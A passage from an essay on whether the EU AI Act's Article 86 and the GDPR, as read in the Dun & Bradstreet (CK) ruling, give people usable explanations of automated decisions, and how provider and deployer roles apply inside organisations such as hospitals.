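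The AI Act leaves people's rights under the GDPR intact, so these delays do not affect the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. For now, that ruling gives a refused applicant a much firmer basis for demanding an explanation than Article 86 does.

### Whether a legal right produces useful explanations

A company can write an explanation that meets a legal requirement but doesn't help the person who receives it. Under Article 86, for example, a lender might write that its scoring system estimated the applicant's ability to pay, that an employee considered the score, and that the main element of the decision was insufficient creditworthiness. This covers the system's role and the main element of the decision, but the applicant could not use it to contest anything.

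CK's case shows that the worry is realistic, because the City of Vienna accepted the company's explanation as sufficient even after a court had found it inadequate. An article from AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have little practical effect because it is overshadowed by the GDPR right and covers only certain high-risk systems. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, is more hopeful, but insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

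The best reply is that the Court of Justice has adopted much the same standard. It judged whether an explanation was adequate by what the person has to do with it, so an empty letter would fail under the GDPR. If judges read "clear and meaningful" in Article 86 of the AI Act the same way, the lender's letter would fail there too. This standard applies the interaction view of explanation in law, and it gives courts a reason to reject a text that is accurate but useless.

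But somebody has to bring the case, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for as long as CK did. She won her first ruling in 2019, and more than five years later the judges in Luxembourg sent the matter back to Vienna for a decision on what the company owed her. A cheaper safeguard would be for companies to test their letters on ordinary readers, for instance by asking them which data lowered the score and what they could dispute. Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 requires such a test.

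Another criticism is that fixed legal categories don't suit people who hold several roles. If a European hospital developed its own sepsis alarm, as Duke did, it would be both provider and deployer. One of its nurses might oversee the alarm, train colleagues and become a patient in the same week.

The Act handles this better than a list of professions would, because its categories depend on what a person or organisation does with a particular system. A hospital can be both provider and deployer, with the duties of each. The rules on takeovers also allow for a company whose role changes. Fixed categories also make it clear who has to supply the information. A law that simply required companies to give each person the explanation she needs would be very difficult to enforce. Buyers also benefit from a standard list of what the information must cover, which US hospitals are about to lose for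 their predictive software.

The categories work less well inside an organisation. "Deployer" can mean a whole hospital, so the official who buys the alarm, the instructor who teaches the night shift and the nurse who responds to the alarm all depend on one set of instructions. Instructions that the hospital's data scientists understand might satisfy Article 13 and still be useless to the nurse. *Recital 72*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that deployers should be able to understand how a system works and know its strengths and limitations, but it doesn't specify which employees need this understanding.

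The same gap would affect a customer like CK. She would probably complain first to a call-centre worker at the phone company, who doesn't oversee the scoring system and may see only that it refused her. Article 86 might oblige the company to give CK an explanation, but it wouldn't ensure that this worker had one to pass on.
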